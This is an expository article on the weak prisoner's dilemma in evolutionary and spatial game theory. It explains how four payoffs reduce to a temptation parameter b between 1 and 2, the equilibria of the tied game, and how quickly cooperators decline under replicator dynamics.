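# The weak prisoner's dilemma: how one temptation parameter b between 1 and 2 stands in for the full game

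## The prisoner's dilemma and games played on a grid

The weak prisoner's dilemma is a simplified version of the prisoner's dilemma, with one adjustable number, b, in place of four separate payoffs. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 1. A defector who meets a cooperator gets b, which is between 1 and 2, and every other payoff is 0. The biologists Martin Nowak and Robert May used the game in 1992 to study cooperation among players who sit on a grid and meet only their neighbours, and it has been a standard game in that field since.

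### The four payoffs

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation usually get the credit for discovering the prisoner's dilemma. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker came up with the story behind the name to explain the game to an audience of psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). In the story, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers both the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, they serve token sentences on a minor charge. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both confess.

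In this story, silence is cooperation (C) and confession is defection (D). In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod used the payoffs that most textbooks still use. The table lists what a player gets.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| Player defects | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

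A game is a strict prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Axelrod also requires 2R > T + S, so that players can't escape the dilemma by taking turns exploiting each other. With the standard values, two players who alternate get 5 in one round and 0 in the next, so they each average 2.5 a round, while steady cooperation gives them 3.

Many authors leave this condition out because it matters mainly in repeated games. It can also matter in a single round if players may randomise. If T is raised to 10, the condition fails, because 6 is less than 10. Two players who each cooperate independently with probability 0.6 can then expect 3.64 each, more than the 3 they would each get if both were certain to cooperate.

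The order of the two lowest payoffs determines which game is being played. Nowak and Sigmund (1999), in *Games on Grids*, start from three inequalities, R > P, T > R and R > S, which make cooperation both worthwhile and fragile. These leave open whether P or S is lowest. If S is lowest, the game is the prisoner's dilemma. If P is lowest, so that T > R > S > P, it is the snowdrift game, also known as chicken or hawk–dove. In that game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would like the other to dig but would rather dig alone than stay stuck. Swapping the 1 and the 0 in the table turns one game into the other.

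### Dominance and equilibrium

Defection strictly dominates cooperation if it gives a higher payoff against every choice the other player could make. In the standard game it does, earning 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. A player can see this from their own payoffs alone, without assuming anything about how clever or selfish the other player is.

A choice is weakly dominant if it never yields less than the alternative and yields more in at least one case. If P drops from 1 to 0 in the standard game, defection becomes only weakly dominant, since it yields more against a cooperator (5 > 3) but the same against a defector (0 = 0).

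A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation lowers their payoff from 1 to 0, but mutual cooperation is not, since switching to defection raises a player's payoff from 3 to 5. An equilibrium is strict if any player who switches alone does worse, as is the case for mutual defection here.

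The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced a related idea in the early 1970s, the evolutionarily stable strategy. Suppose that everyone in a large population plays A and a few mutants turn up who play B. Strategy A is evolutionarily stable if, for every such B, one of two things holds:

- A earns more against A than B earns against A; or
- the two earn the same against A, but A earns more against B than B earns against B.

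In the standard game, defection meets the first condition because a defector gets 1 against a defector, while a cooperator gets 0. Cooperation fails because a defector gets 5 against a cooperator, while another cooperator gets only 3.

The clause about ties rules out some Nash equilibria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives an example in which two A-players get 2 each and players in any other pairing get 1 each. "Everyone plays B" is a Nash equilibrium of this game because a lone A-player also gets 1, so it neither gains nor loses by deviating. Selection therefore doesn't remove it, and once a second A-player appears, the two can earn 2 from each other and start to spread. This means B is not evolutionarily stable, even though it is a Nash equilibrium. Nowak (2006), in *Evolutionary Games*, ranks the concepts by strength: every strict Nash equilibrium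 is evolutionarily stable, and every evolutionarily stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium, but neither statement is true in reverse.

### From reasoning players to populations

Classical game theory studies rational individuals who choose between options to get the highest payoff, knowing that the other players are doing the same. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) describes evolutionary game theory as the study of whole populations in which each member has a fixed strategy. Strategies with high payoffs spread, whether offspring inherit them or people learn or copy them. As they spread, they change the payoffs of the other strategies, so the theory has to follow this feedback loop over time.

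The simplest description of that loop is the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978. In words, a strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to the difference between its own payoff and the population's average payoff. In symbols, if xᵢ is the share of strategy i, fᵢ its expected payoff and φ the average payoff, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − φ).

The replicator equation assumes a very large population without mutation, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else (a "well-mixed" population). It can describe imitation as well as births and deaths. Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that the equation also results when each player looks at one randomly chosen other player and, if that player earned more, copies them with a probability proportional to the difference in earnings.

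With only cooperators and defectors, let x be the share of cooperators. The equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D).

A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and a defector with probability 1 − x, so f_C = Rx + S(1 − x), and in the same way f_D = Tx + P(1 − x). Subtracting gives

f_C − f_D = −[(T − R)x + (P − S)(1 − x)].

Both T − R and P − S are positive in a strict prisoner's dilemma, so the expression is negative at any mixture. Cooperators always earn less than defectors, so their share falls. With the standard values, f_C is 3x and f_D is 1 + 4x, so f_C − f_D is −(1 + x). Cooperators average 2.7 and defectors 4.6 when nine players in ten cooperate, and 0.3 and 1.4 when one in ten does.

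The cooperators' share approaches zero but does not reach it in finite time. A population with no defectors stays cooperative, because the equation cannot introduce an absent strategy, but even a small group of defectors starts the decline. Selection lowers the average payoff as cooperation falls, from 3 when everyone cooperates towards 1 when nobody does.

In 1980, Ethan Akin proved more generally that in any symmetric two-player game, the replicator equation eliminates all strictly dominated strategies in the limit if every strategy is present at the start. The theorem does not cover strategies that are only weakly dominated.

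### The game on a grid

The calculation above assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. A spatial game drops that assumption by fixing one player in each cell of a square grid. Each player plays C or D unconditionally, with no memory of what its neighbours did. In every round, each player plays the game once with each neighbour and adds up the payoffs. Each then compares the totals in its neighbourhood, including its own, and copies the strategy of the highest scorer. All players update simultaneously before the next round. The copying can be read as imitation, or as a successful neighbour's offspring moving into the cell.

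These rules are deterministic, except perhaps in how they break ties. Nowak (2006) notes in *Spatial Games* that the outcome depends only on the payoffs and the starting arrangement. Such a system is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change state at the same time according to a fixed local rule.

Two definitions of "neighbour" are common. The Moore neighbourhood is the eight surrounding cells, and the von Neumann neighbourhood is the four cells that share a side. A cell's next strategy depends on its neighbours' scores, which depend on the neighbours' own neighbours, so a player's influence extends beyond its neighbourhood. With the Moore neighbourhood, the 25 cells in a 5 × 5 square determine the middle cell's next strategy. Some versions also let each player play against itself, which adds one more payoff to its total.

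On a finite grid with the Moore neighbourhood, a player on the side has only five neighbours and a player in the corner only three, so their total payoffs are not comparable with those of players in the interior. Most modellers therefore use periodic boundaries, joining the right edge to the left and the top to the bottom, so that every cell has the same number of neighbours.

Axelrod had already built a grid of this kind, with 14 by 18 cells and wrapped borders. Players using 63 strategies from his computer tournament played repeated games with their four neighbours, and each player then adopted the strategy of its most successful neighbour. He also placed a single unconditional defector among players of Tit for Tat, who begin by cooperating and then repeat the other player's last move. The defectors spread in long branching lines that bypassed islands of cooperators. Nowak and May removed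 the repetition and memory and found that cooperators could still persist.

A simple example shows how that is possible. Suppose that cooperators fill the left half of a large grid and defectors the right half, with the standard payoffs and four neighbours each. A cooperator on the border has three cooperating neighbours and one defecting one, so it scores 3 × 3 + 0 = 9. The defector next to it has one cooperating neighbour and three defecting ones, so it scores 5 + 3 × 1 = 8. That defector's highest-scoring neighbour is the cooperator with 9, so it switches to cooperation. The border cooperator keeps cooperating because its highest-scoring neighbour is the cooperator behind it, with 12. The border moves one column to the right, and does so again in the next round. In a well-mixed population with the same half-and-half split, cooperators would average 1.5 per game and defectors 3.

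If each player has eight neighbours and nothing else changes, a cooperator on the border has five cooperating neighbours and three defecting ones, and scores 15. The defector opposite has three cooperating neighbours and five defecting ones, and scores 20, so it does not switch. The cooperator does not switch either, because the cooperator behind it scores 24, and so the border does not move.

The result therefore depends on how 3R + S compares with T + 3P in one case, and how 5R + 3S compares with 3T + 5P in the other, so all four payoffs matter. Testing every combination of payoffs on different grids and from different starting arrangements would take many simulations.

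### The weak matrix

Nowak and May simplified the payoffs to this:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | 0 |
| Player defects | b | 0 |

In the weak prisoner's dilemma, R is 1, T is b, and both P and S are 0, so only b, the temptation to defect, can vary. This is convenient, but it means that a player facing a defector scores 0 whether they cooperate or defect, whereas in the standard game they would score one point less by cooperating.

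Opinions differ on how much the tie between P and S matters when this one-parameter game stands in for the full prisoner's dilemma. Nowak and Sigmund describe the tie as the limiting case between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such ties leave the nature of the dilemma intact, since defecting still seems rational and still leaves both players worse off than if they had cooperated. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, warn that the tie narrows the range of situations a model can cover.

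## How four payoffs are reduced to the single number b

Reducing the four payoffs to one requires rescaling them and then choosing to set S equal to P. Rescaling preserves everything that matters to a player choosing between C and D. Setting S equal to P changes the game because it removes one of the two reasons to defect.

### Changing the scale

Adding the same amount to all four payoffs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't affect which choice pays more, just as switching from Fahrenheit to Celsius doesn't affect which of two days was warmer. Modellers use this freedom to give R and P fixed values. They subtract P from every payoff, which makes the punishment 0, and then divide by R − P, which makes the reward 1. The other two payoffs become

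T′ = (T − P)/(R − P) and S′ = (S − P)/(R − P).

Axelrod's payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 2 gives T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5. With the original payoffs, a player who defects instead of cooperating gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 point against a defector. With the new payoffs, these gains are 1 and 0.5, so the first is still twice the second.

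Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, notes that R and P can be set to fixed values in any game where R is greater than P. If P is greater, swapping the labels C and D makes R the larger payoff. Only T and S then vary, so each game is a point on a plane with T on one axis and S on the other.

The same two numbers can take a form that is easier to interpret. Let Dg = T − R be what a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, and Dr = P − S what a player loses by being exploited. Dg measures greed and Dr measures fear. With R = 1 and P = 0, the matrix is

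| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −Dr |
| Player defects | 1 + Dg | 0 |

Ito and Tanimoto (2018), in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*, define the "gamble-intending" dilemma as Dg = (T − R)/(R − P) and the "risk-averting" dilemma as Dr = (P − S)/(R − P). Axelrod's game has Dg = 1 and Dr = 0.5. Without the division by R − P, multiplying every payoff by ten would make the dilemma look ten times as strong.

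### When the change of scale leaves the dynamics alone

In a well-mixed population under the replicator equation, rescaling the payoffs changes only how fast the population evolves. With Axelrod's payoffs, cooperators earn 1 + x less than defectors, where x is the cooperators' share. After rescaling, they earn (1 + x)/2 less, so their share falls through the same values but takes twice as long. *Social efficiency deficit deciphers social dilemmas* (Arefin, Kabir and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats all games with the same scaled Dg and Dr as evolutionarily equivalent, although infinitely many sets of four payoffs give each pair.

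The same is true on a grid where everyone has the same number of neighbours and copies the highest scorer. In the earlier example of a straight border, where each player has four neighbours, the border cooperator scored 9 and the defector opposite scored 8. With the new payoffs they score 2.5 and 2, because subtracting P from each of the four games lowers both totals by 4P, and dividing by 2 then halves them. The cooperator still scores higher, so the border still moves.

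Nowak and Sigmund call it obvious that this normalisation does not affect the game's dynamics. That is right for the grids they discuss, but it can fail when players have different numbers of neighbours. Suppose a cooperator with four neighbours, three of whom cooperate, is next to a defector with six neighbours, five of whom defect. With Axelrod's payoffs, the cooperator scores 9 and the defector scores 5 + 5 = 10. After normalisation, the cooperator scores 2.5 and the defector scores 2. The order reverses because the defector plays more games, so subtracting P from each payoff lowers its total more. Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein avoid this problem in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* by giving each player its average payoff per game, since subtracting P lowers every average by the same amount.

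The same problem arises at the edges of a square grid that doesn't wrap round. In *Necessity and Chance*, the written version of a January 1994 lecture, May shows simulations on such grids but reports that wrapping the edges doesn't change the results qualitatively.

Whether rescaling the payoffs changes the outcome also depends on the copying rule. Under one of the three rules Hauert compares, players copy the highest scorer, so only the order of the scores matters. Under another, they copy a better-scoring neighbour with a probability proportional to the difference in scores. Subtracting a constant from every payoff doesn't change that difference, but halving the payoffs halves the probability unless the modeller doubles the factor that multiplies the difference.

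Under Hauert's remaining rule, a player adopts a strategy with a probability proportional to the score itself, so the choice of zero point for the payoffs affects the outcome. If the only scores to choose between are 9 and 8, the higher scorer is copied 53% of the time, compared with 56% if they are 2.5 and 2. A cooperator surrounded by four defectors would now score −2, which can't serve as a probability weight because it is negative.

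Many later studies use the Fermi rule, in which a player picks a random neighbour and copies it with probability

1/(1 + exp(−Δ/K)),

where Δ is the neighbour's score minus the player's own and K is the level of noise. If Δ = 1 and K = 1, the probability is 73%. Halving the payoffs lowers it to 62%, and halving K as well brings it back to 73%. Two studies that use the same K but different payoff scales are therefore not studying the same amount of noise.

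### A map of the games

The signs of Dg and Dr determine the kind of game, because Dg gives the better reply to a cooperator and Dr the better reply to a defector. Ito and Tanimoto draw the plane with four quarters:

- If both are positive, defecting is always better and the game is a strict prisoner's dilemma.
- If Dg is positive and Dr negative, it pays to do the opposite of the other player, as in the snowdrift game.
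- If Dg is negative and Dr positive, it pays to do the same as the other player. This is the stag hunt.
- If both are negative, cooperating is always better and there is no dilemma.

Hauert's map is finer, with one region for each of the 12 possible orders of the payoffs. He reserves the name chicken, or hawk–dove, for games in which S is between 0 and 1. If S is above 1, cooperating with a defector gives a higher payoff than mutual cooperation, and the game has other names.

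A donation game is a strict prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit β. Two cooperators get β − c each, a lone cooperator gets −c, a lone defector gets β, and two defectors get nothing. Defecting saves a player c whatever the other one does, so greed and fear are equal. Dividing by R − P, which is β − c, gives

Dg = Dr = c/(β − c).

All donation games are therefore on the diagonal of the plane. With β = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1, and both terms are 0.5. Nowak and Sigmund's example of a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, is this same donation game with 1 added to every payoff.

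The snowdrift example swaps the two lowest payoffs, giving T = 4, R = 3, P = 0 and S = 1. After rescaling, Dg is 1/3 and Dr is −1/3. Arefin and colleagues use a family of snowdrift games with this symmetry, in which T − R = S − P. In a well-mixed population, these games settle at half cooperators and half defectors.

| Game | T, R, P, S | Rescaled T | Rescaled S | Dg | Dr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
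| Axelrod's values | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Donation game, β = 3, c = 1 | 3, 2, 0, −1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Snowdrift example | 4, 3, 0, 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Weak prisoner's dilemma, b = 1.5 | 1.5, 1, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

### Setting S equal to P

The weak prisoner's dilemma has Dr = 0 and Dg = b − 1. It lies on the boundary between the strict prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, and raising b moves the game along that boundary.

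Rescaling the payoffs cannot turn a strict prisoner's dilemma, where P > S, into a weak one, where P = S, because it multiplies P − S by a positive number and so leaves the gap positive. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm state explicitly that setting P = S is a restriction on the prisoner's dilemma, not a normalisation of it. The two are easy to confuse because both put convenient round numbers in the payoff matrix.

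A strict prisoner's dilemma therefore has no single value of b, because b depends on how the two lowest payoffs are made equal. In Axelrod's game, raising S from 0 to 1 gives payoffs of 5, 3, 1, 1 and b = 2. Lowering P from 1 to 0 gives 5, 3, 0, 0 and b = 5/3, while moving both to 0.5 gives b = 1.8. All three choices are reasonable, and the differences in b can matter when the game is played on a grid.

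Writers also disagree about how to classify games on the line. Arefin and colleagues count games with positive Dg and Dr = 0 as chicken. Ito and Tanimoto require both terms to be positive for a prisoner's dilemma and Dr to be negative for chicken, so these games are neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy would call them weak prisoner's dilemmas, but its definition also covers games in which T equals R and P is greater than S, where there is fear but no greed. Those games are on the border with the stag hunt. In work on spatial games, "weak" normally means that P equals S.

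Another way to reduce the game to one parameter is to keep Dg = Dr instead of setting P = S. *Trading Payoffs to Enlarged Neighborhoods* (2022) uses a donation game with the cost fixed at 1 and varies the benefit. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) fixes both T − R and P − S at 1 and varies R − P. Both papers use the same family of games, since Dg = Dr = 1/(R − P) in each, and defection remains strictly dominant.

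Many papers on the donation game, including *Trading Payoffs to Enlarged Neighborhoods*, use b for the benefit rather than the temptation. Raising the benefit weakens the dilemma, while raising b in the weak prisoner's dilemma strengthens it. Two graphs of cooperation against "b" can therefore slope in opposite directions without the models contradicting each other.

Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start by letting Dg and Dr each vary between 0 and 1, which gives a square on the plane. The weak game with b from 1 to 2 is one side of the square, and the donation games with β at least twice c lie on its diagonal. They choose the diagonal for their simulations of learning agents, citing earlier findings that cooperation responds more to Dr than to Dg. If that holds generally, the weak game leaves out the more influential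 term, Dr.

### Why b is between 1 and 2

The lower bound comes from T > R. Since T is b and R is 1, b must be greater than 1.

At b = 1, both Dg and Dr are 0. A player gets 1 from a cooperator and 0 from a defector whatever they do, so their choice affects only the other player's payoff. Below 1, cooperating earns a higher payoff against a cooperator and the same payoff against a defector, so there is no temptation to defect.

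The upper bound on b comes from Axelrod's condition on taking turns, 2R > T + S, which Schweitzer and colleagues also include in their definition of the prisoner's dilemma. With R = 1, T = b and S = 0, the condition becomes b < 2.

For rescaled games in general, the condition is 2 > (1 + Dg) − Dr, or

Dg − Dr < 1.

The greater the fear, the higher the limit on greed. In Axelrod's rescaled game S is −0.5, so the condition holds for any T below 2.5. The game's actual T of 2 is well within that limit, whereas b = 2 is the end of the range for the weak game. Donation games never reach the limit, because Dg − Dr is always 0.

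If b is above 2, a cooperator and a defector together earn more than two cooperators. With b = 3, the mixed pair earns 3 and the cooperating pair earns 2. Two players who take turns average 1.5 a round, compared with 1 for steady cooperation. Full cooperation is no longer the best outcome for a whole population either. If a share x of a well-mixed population cooperates, the average payoff is

x² + bx(1 − x),

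which is highest at x = b/(2(b − 1)) when b is above 2. For b = 3, the best share is three-quarters, and the average payoff there is 1.125. The population benefits from having some defectors, because exploitation creates more for the defector than it takes from the cooperator.

Arefin and colleagues find the same thing in their snowdrift games. Once S is more than half of R, a cooperator and a defector together earn more than two cooperators do, and a mixed population does best. Dg − Dr again passes 1 at this point.

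An individual player has the same incentives on either side of b = 2, gaining by defecting against a cooperator and being indifferent against a defector. May requires only that b be greater than 1. In the simulations he describes, small clusters of cooperators stop growing at b = 2, for a reason unrelated to taking turns. Players have eight neighbours and also play against themselves. Each member of a 2 × 2 block of cooperators scores 4, including 1 from itself, and a defector touching two of them scores 2b, so the block can grow while 4 > 2b, or b < 2.

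Without self-play, each cooperator in the block scores 3, and the limit drops to 3/2. Larger blocks can survive well beyond b = 2 under the same rules. Nowak shows that a 3 × 3 block survives until b reaches 8/3, because its central member scores 8 and the best-placed defector beside the block scores 3b. The bound of 2 limits which games count as a prisoner's dilemma, but cooperators on a grid can persist on either side of it.

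### Why Nowak and May tied the payoffs

In his lecture, May justifies the choice by saying that it leaves b as the model's only parameter while "preserving the essentials of the PD". In his later book, Nowak gives simplicity as the aim.

Using b alone makes the game much simpler to analyse on a grid. A cooperator's total is the number of cooperators it plays, and a defector's total is b times the number of cooperators it plays. Comparing any two players means comparing whole numbers with multiples of b, so the outcome can change only when b passes certain fractions, such as 3/2 or 8/5. A small set of simulations can therefore cover the whole range from 1 to 2. If Dr also varies, the same comparisons divide a plane into regions, and there are many more cases to simulate.

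May also reports that none of the findings changes qualitatively if the tie between P and S is broken by setting P to a positive number ε well below 1, which restores the strict order T > R > P > S. Nowak writes the matrix with ε in the mutual-defection cell and then lets ε shrink to zero. In the plane, Dr is then ε/(1 − ε), so the game approaches the line Dr = 0 from the side of the strict prisoner's dilemma.

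We can also approach the tied game from the other side, by keeping P at 0 and giving S a small positive value. This makes it a snowdrift game, in which a well-mixed population keeps some cooperators. Hauert gives the cooperators' equilibrium share as S/(S + T − 1). With T = 1.5, that is 17% when S is 0.1 and 2% when S is 0.01, and it goes to zero as S does. This is why Nowak and Sigmund can describe the tied game as a limit of both the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game.

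How small the punishment payoff ε has to be depends on b. On a grid with eight neighbours and no self-play, a cooperator on a straight border scores 5 and the defector opposite scores 3b + 5ε, so the cooperators advance only if ε is less than (5 − 3b)/5. This limit is 0.22 for b = 1.3 but only 0.04 for b = 1.6. A punishment payoff of 0.1 would therefore let the cooperators advance at b = 1.3 but stop the border at b = 1.6.

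Barnett (2013), in *Spatial Reciprocity and the Evolution of Cooperation*, objects that Nowak's matrix is not a true prisoner's dilemma, because defection does not strictly dominate. She accepts that cooperation on the grid can survive a positive P up to a limit, but adds that some choices of three payoffs rule out cooperation whatever the fourth is. A straight border between cooperators and defectors shows how this can happen. With R = 1, S = 0 and P = 0.4, a cooperator on the border scores 5 and the defector opposite scores 3T + 2, which is more than 5 for every T above 1, so the cooperators cannot advance at any permissible T.

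May's claim and Barnett's are compatible, since May limits his to values of P well below the reward. But setting ε to a small value tests only games close to the line. Axelrod's game is not close to it, because after rescaling its Dr is half the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

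## Whether defection still wins when two payoffs are tied

In the weak prisoner's dilemma, a player gains b − 1 by defecting against a cooperator and nothing by defecting against a defector, so defection is only weakly dominant. Defectors still take over a well-mixed population, but the tie adds equilibria that the strict game does not have and makes cooperators disappear much more slowly.

### Two rational players

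If the other player cooperates with probability q, the expected payoff from defecting is (b − 1)q higher than from cooperating. With b = 1.5, the gain is 0.25 when q is one half and 0.005 when q is 1%. It is zero only if the other player is certain to defect.

The Nash equilibria follow from checking each pair of choices:

- (C, C) is not an equilibrium, because either player can raise their payoff from 1 to b by defecting.
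- (C, D) is an equilibrium. The cooperator gets 0 and would still get 0 by defecting, while the defector gets b and would get only 1 by cooperating.
- (D, C) is an equilibrium for the same reason, with the players swapped.
- (D, D) is an equilibrium, because each player gets 0 and would still get 0 by cooperating.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that mutual defection is not a strict equilibrium here, but calls it "the only Nash equilibrium in the weaker sense" that neither player can do better by changing alone. The check of (C, D) shows this is wrong when P = S. It is also wrong for the entry's other kind of weak prisoner's dilemma, in which T = R and P > S, because neither player gains by abandoning mutual cooperation alone. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Szabó and Fáth's review for physicists, counts (C, D) and (D, C) as equilibria of the weak game.

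Players may also randomise. Suppose that one cooperates with probability p and the other with probability q. The first player's expected payoff is

q[b − (b − 1)p].

The first player's payoff is highest at p = 0 if q is above 0, and is 0 for every p if q is 0. The same holds for the other player with p and q swapped, so a pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when at least one player defects for certain. On a square with p along one side and q along the other, the equilibria fill the two edges that meet at (D, D), whereas in the strict prisoner's dilemma that corner is the only equilibrium.

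None of the equilibria in the weak game is strict, and some are better for the players than others. Moving from (D, D) to (D, C) raises one player's payoff from 0 to b and leaves the other's at 0.

The encyclopedia suggests that rational players would reach mutual defection if it were the only equilibrium, but here it is not. Players also can't solve the game by ruling out strictly dominated choices, because there are none. A better argument for defecting is that neither player can be quite certain what the other will do. Game theorists account for this with a stricter test, trembling-hand perfection, which requires a choice to remain a best reply when the other player has a small chance of making a mistake. Only (D, D) passes. At (C, D), a cooperator who allows for a 1% chance that the other player will cooperate by mistake does better to defect.

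Defection also wins when rational players are unsure of each other's payoffs. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2012) cites a 1990 result by Eddie Dekel and Drew Fudenberg that such players can be expected to discard weakly dominated choices once, and after that only strictly dominated ones. In the weak game, the first step leaves only defection.

### One population

A well-mixed population cannot settle on (C, D), because its members all come from the same pool and none has the fixed role of cooperator. Szabó and Fáth point out that the equilibria of such a population are always symmetric, meaning both players use the same strategy. Setting p = q in the result above leaves only p = q = 0, which is (D, D).

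Defection is also evolutionarily stable, but only because of the clause about ties. A cooperating mutant earns 0 against defectors, the same as defectors earn against each other, but a defector earns b against the mutant, while the mutant earns only 1 against another mutant. Mutants that cooperate with probability q also fail, because defectors earn bq against them, while they earn bq − (b − 1)q² against each other, which is less for any q above 0.

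*Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) explains that, in the replicator equation, rare cooperators grow at the rate S − P and rare defectors at the rate T − R. In the strict game, S − P is negative, so a few cooperators among many defectors start to decline at once. In the weak game, their growth rate is initially 0, while defectors who appear among cooperators grow at the rate b − 1.

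A growth rate of 0 does not determine whether cooperators disappear. Imhof (2005), in *The long-run behavior of the stochastic replicator dynamics*, notes that weakly dominated strategies can survive under the replicator equation, so the weak game requires a separate calculation.

### How fast cooperators disappear

If a share x of the population cooperates, cooperators earn x on average and defectors earn bx. Putting the difference into the replicator equation gives

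dx/dt = −(b − 1)x²(1 − x).

This is negative at every mixture, so cooperators decline from any starting share and vanish in the limit. Integrating the equation gives the time it takes:

(b − 1)t = 1/x + ln((1 − x)/x) − A,

where A is the value of 1/x + ln((1 − x)/x) at the start. Once x is small, 1/x is much larger than the other terms, and the share of cooperators is roughly 1/((b − 1)t).

In *Mathematical Models of Cooperation*, Hauert derives a growth rate of −c(1 − x) for cooperators in the donation game, so dx/dt = −cx(1 − x). When cooperators are rare, x falls as e^(−ct).

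In the rescaled donation game with β = 3 and c = 1, greed and fear are both 0.5 and dx/dt = −0.5x(1 − x). The weak game with b = 1.5 is a fair comparison because it has the same greed but no fear. The table gives the time cooperators take to fall from half the population to smaller shares, calculated from the exact solutions of the two games' equations.

| Share of cooperators | Donation game | Weak game, b = 1.5 |
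|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 205 |
| 0.1% | 13.8 | 2,010 |
| 0.01% | 18.4 | 20,014 |

When cooperators are rare in the donation game, their share halves every 1.4 units of time. In the weak game, their share takes about 200 units to fall from 1% to 0.5%, and about 400 to halve again. The decline slows because defectors in the weak game earn more than cooperators only by exploiting them, and there are fewer cooperators left to exploit.

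The two games differ much less while cooperators are common. *Prisoner's Dilemma on Real Social Networks* (2020) starts a donation game with 19 cooperators for every defector, and the defectors still take over. From the same starting mix, cooperators fall to half the population after 5.9 units of time in the donation game above and after 7.8 in the weak game.

The size of b affects only how fast cooperators decline. Their share falls from half to 1% in 1,026 time units when b = 1.1 and in 103 when b = 2, and they vanish in both cases. The same is true when b exceeds 2. *Social Network Reciprocity as a Phase Transition in Evolutionary Cooperation* (Floría, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2008) drops the condition 2R > T + S.

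The Fermi rule leads to the same end state. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, show that in a well-mixed population

dx/dt = −x(1 − x) tanh(Δ/2K),

where Δ is now the defectors' average score minus the cooperators'. Cooperators die out at every noise level K, so the extinction threshold is b = 1. With four games per player, b = 1.5 and K = 0.1, the last factor is tanh(10x). It is close to 1 while more than a fifth of the population cooperates, so the decline is fast at first. When cooperators are rare it is about 10x, and their share falls only as 1/(10t).

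Szabó and Fáth describe the decay under both equations as algebraic, meaning it follows a power of t. That is correct for the tied game, but if P is greater than S, both equations give exponential decay.

The slow decline also depends on measuring success by the absolute difference in payoffs. Szabó and Fáth give another version of the replicator equation, associated with Maynard Smith, which divides that difference by the population's average payoff. In the weak game, the average payoff also approaches 0 as cooperators disappear, so the division cancels one factor of x. Cooperators then eventually decline exponentially at the rate (b − 1)/b, or 1/3 for b = 1.5. If every player also receives a fixed positive payoff from outside the game, the average payoff no longer approaches 0 and the 1/t decline returns.

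### Breaking the tie

Rare cooperators have a growth rate of exactly 0 in the weak game, so a tiny difference between P and S is enough to change what eventually happens to them.

Suppose first that mutual defection pays a small amount ε instead of 0. The equation becomes

dx/dt = −x(1 − x)[(b − 1)x + ε(1 − x)].

While the cooperators' share x is well above ε/(b − 1), the term with b − 1 is larger and the population behaves much as it does in the tied game. Below that share, the term with ε is larger and cooperators decline exponentially at the rate ε. With b = 1.5 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 2%. If cooperators start at half the population, they fall to 10% after 19 units of time, compared with 20 in the tied game. They fall to 1% after 114 units instead of 205, and to 0.1% after 310 instead of 2,010.

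If P stays at 0 but a cooperator who meets a defector earns a small amount δ, the game becomes a snowdrift game and some cooperators survive. From the formula in Hauert's *2×2 games* (2003), their final share is δ/(b − 1 + δ), or about 2% for b = 1.5 and δ = 0.01. Cooperators earn more than defectors below this share and less above it, so the population returns to it after a disturbance. A few cooperators can therefore invade a population of defectors, which is impossible in the tied game.

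The table compares the three games for b = 1.5. The rates come from the replicator equation close to each end state.

| | P = 0.01, S = 0 | P = S = 0 | P = 0, S = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibria without randomising | (D, D) | (C, D), (D, C), (D, D) | (C, D), (D, C) |
| Final share of cooperators | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Approach to that share | exponential, rate 0.01 | as 1/(0.5t) | exponential, rate 0.0098 |

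The tied game has all the equilibria of the two games produced by slightly raising either P or S. Raising P makes (D, D) strict and removes (C, D) and (D, C), since a lone cooperator would now gain by defecting. Raising S removes (D, D), since either player would now gain by cooperating.

The closer b is to 1, the more a small change in S matters. If S rises by δ = 0.01, cooperators end up as 1% of the population at b = 2, 17% at b = 1.05 and 50% at b = 1.01.

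### What the tie costs

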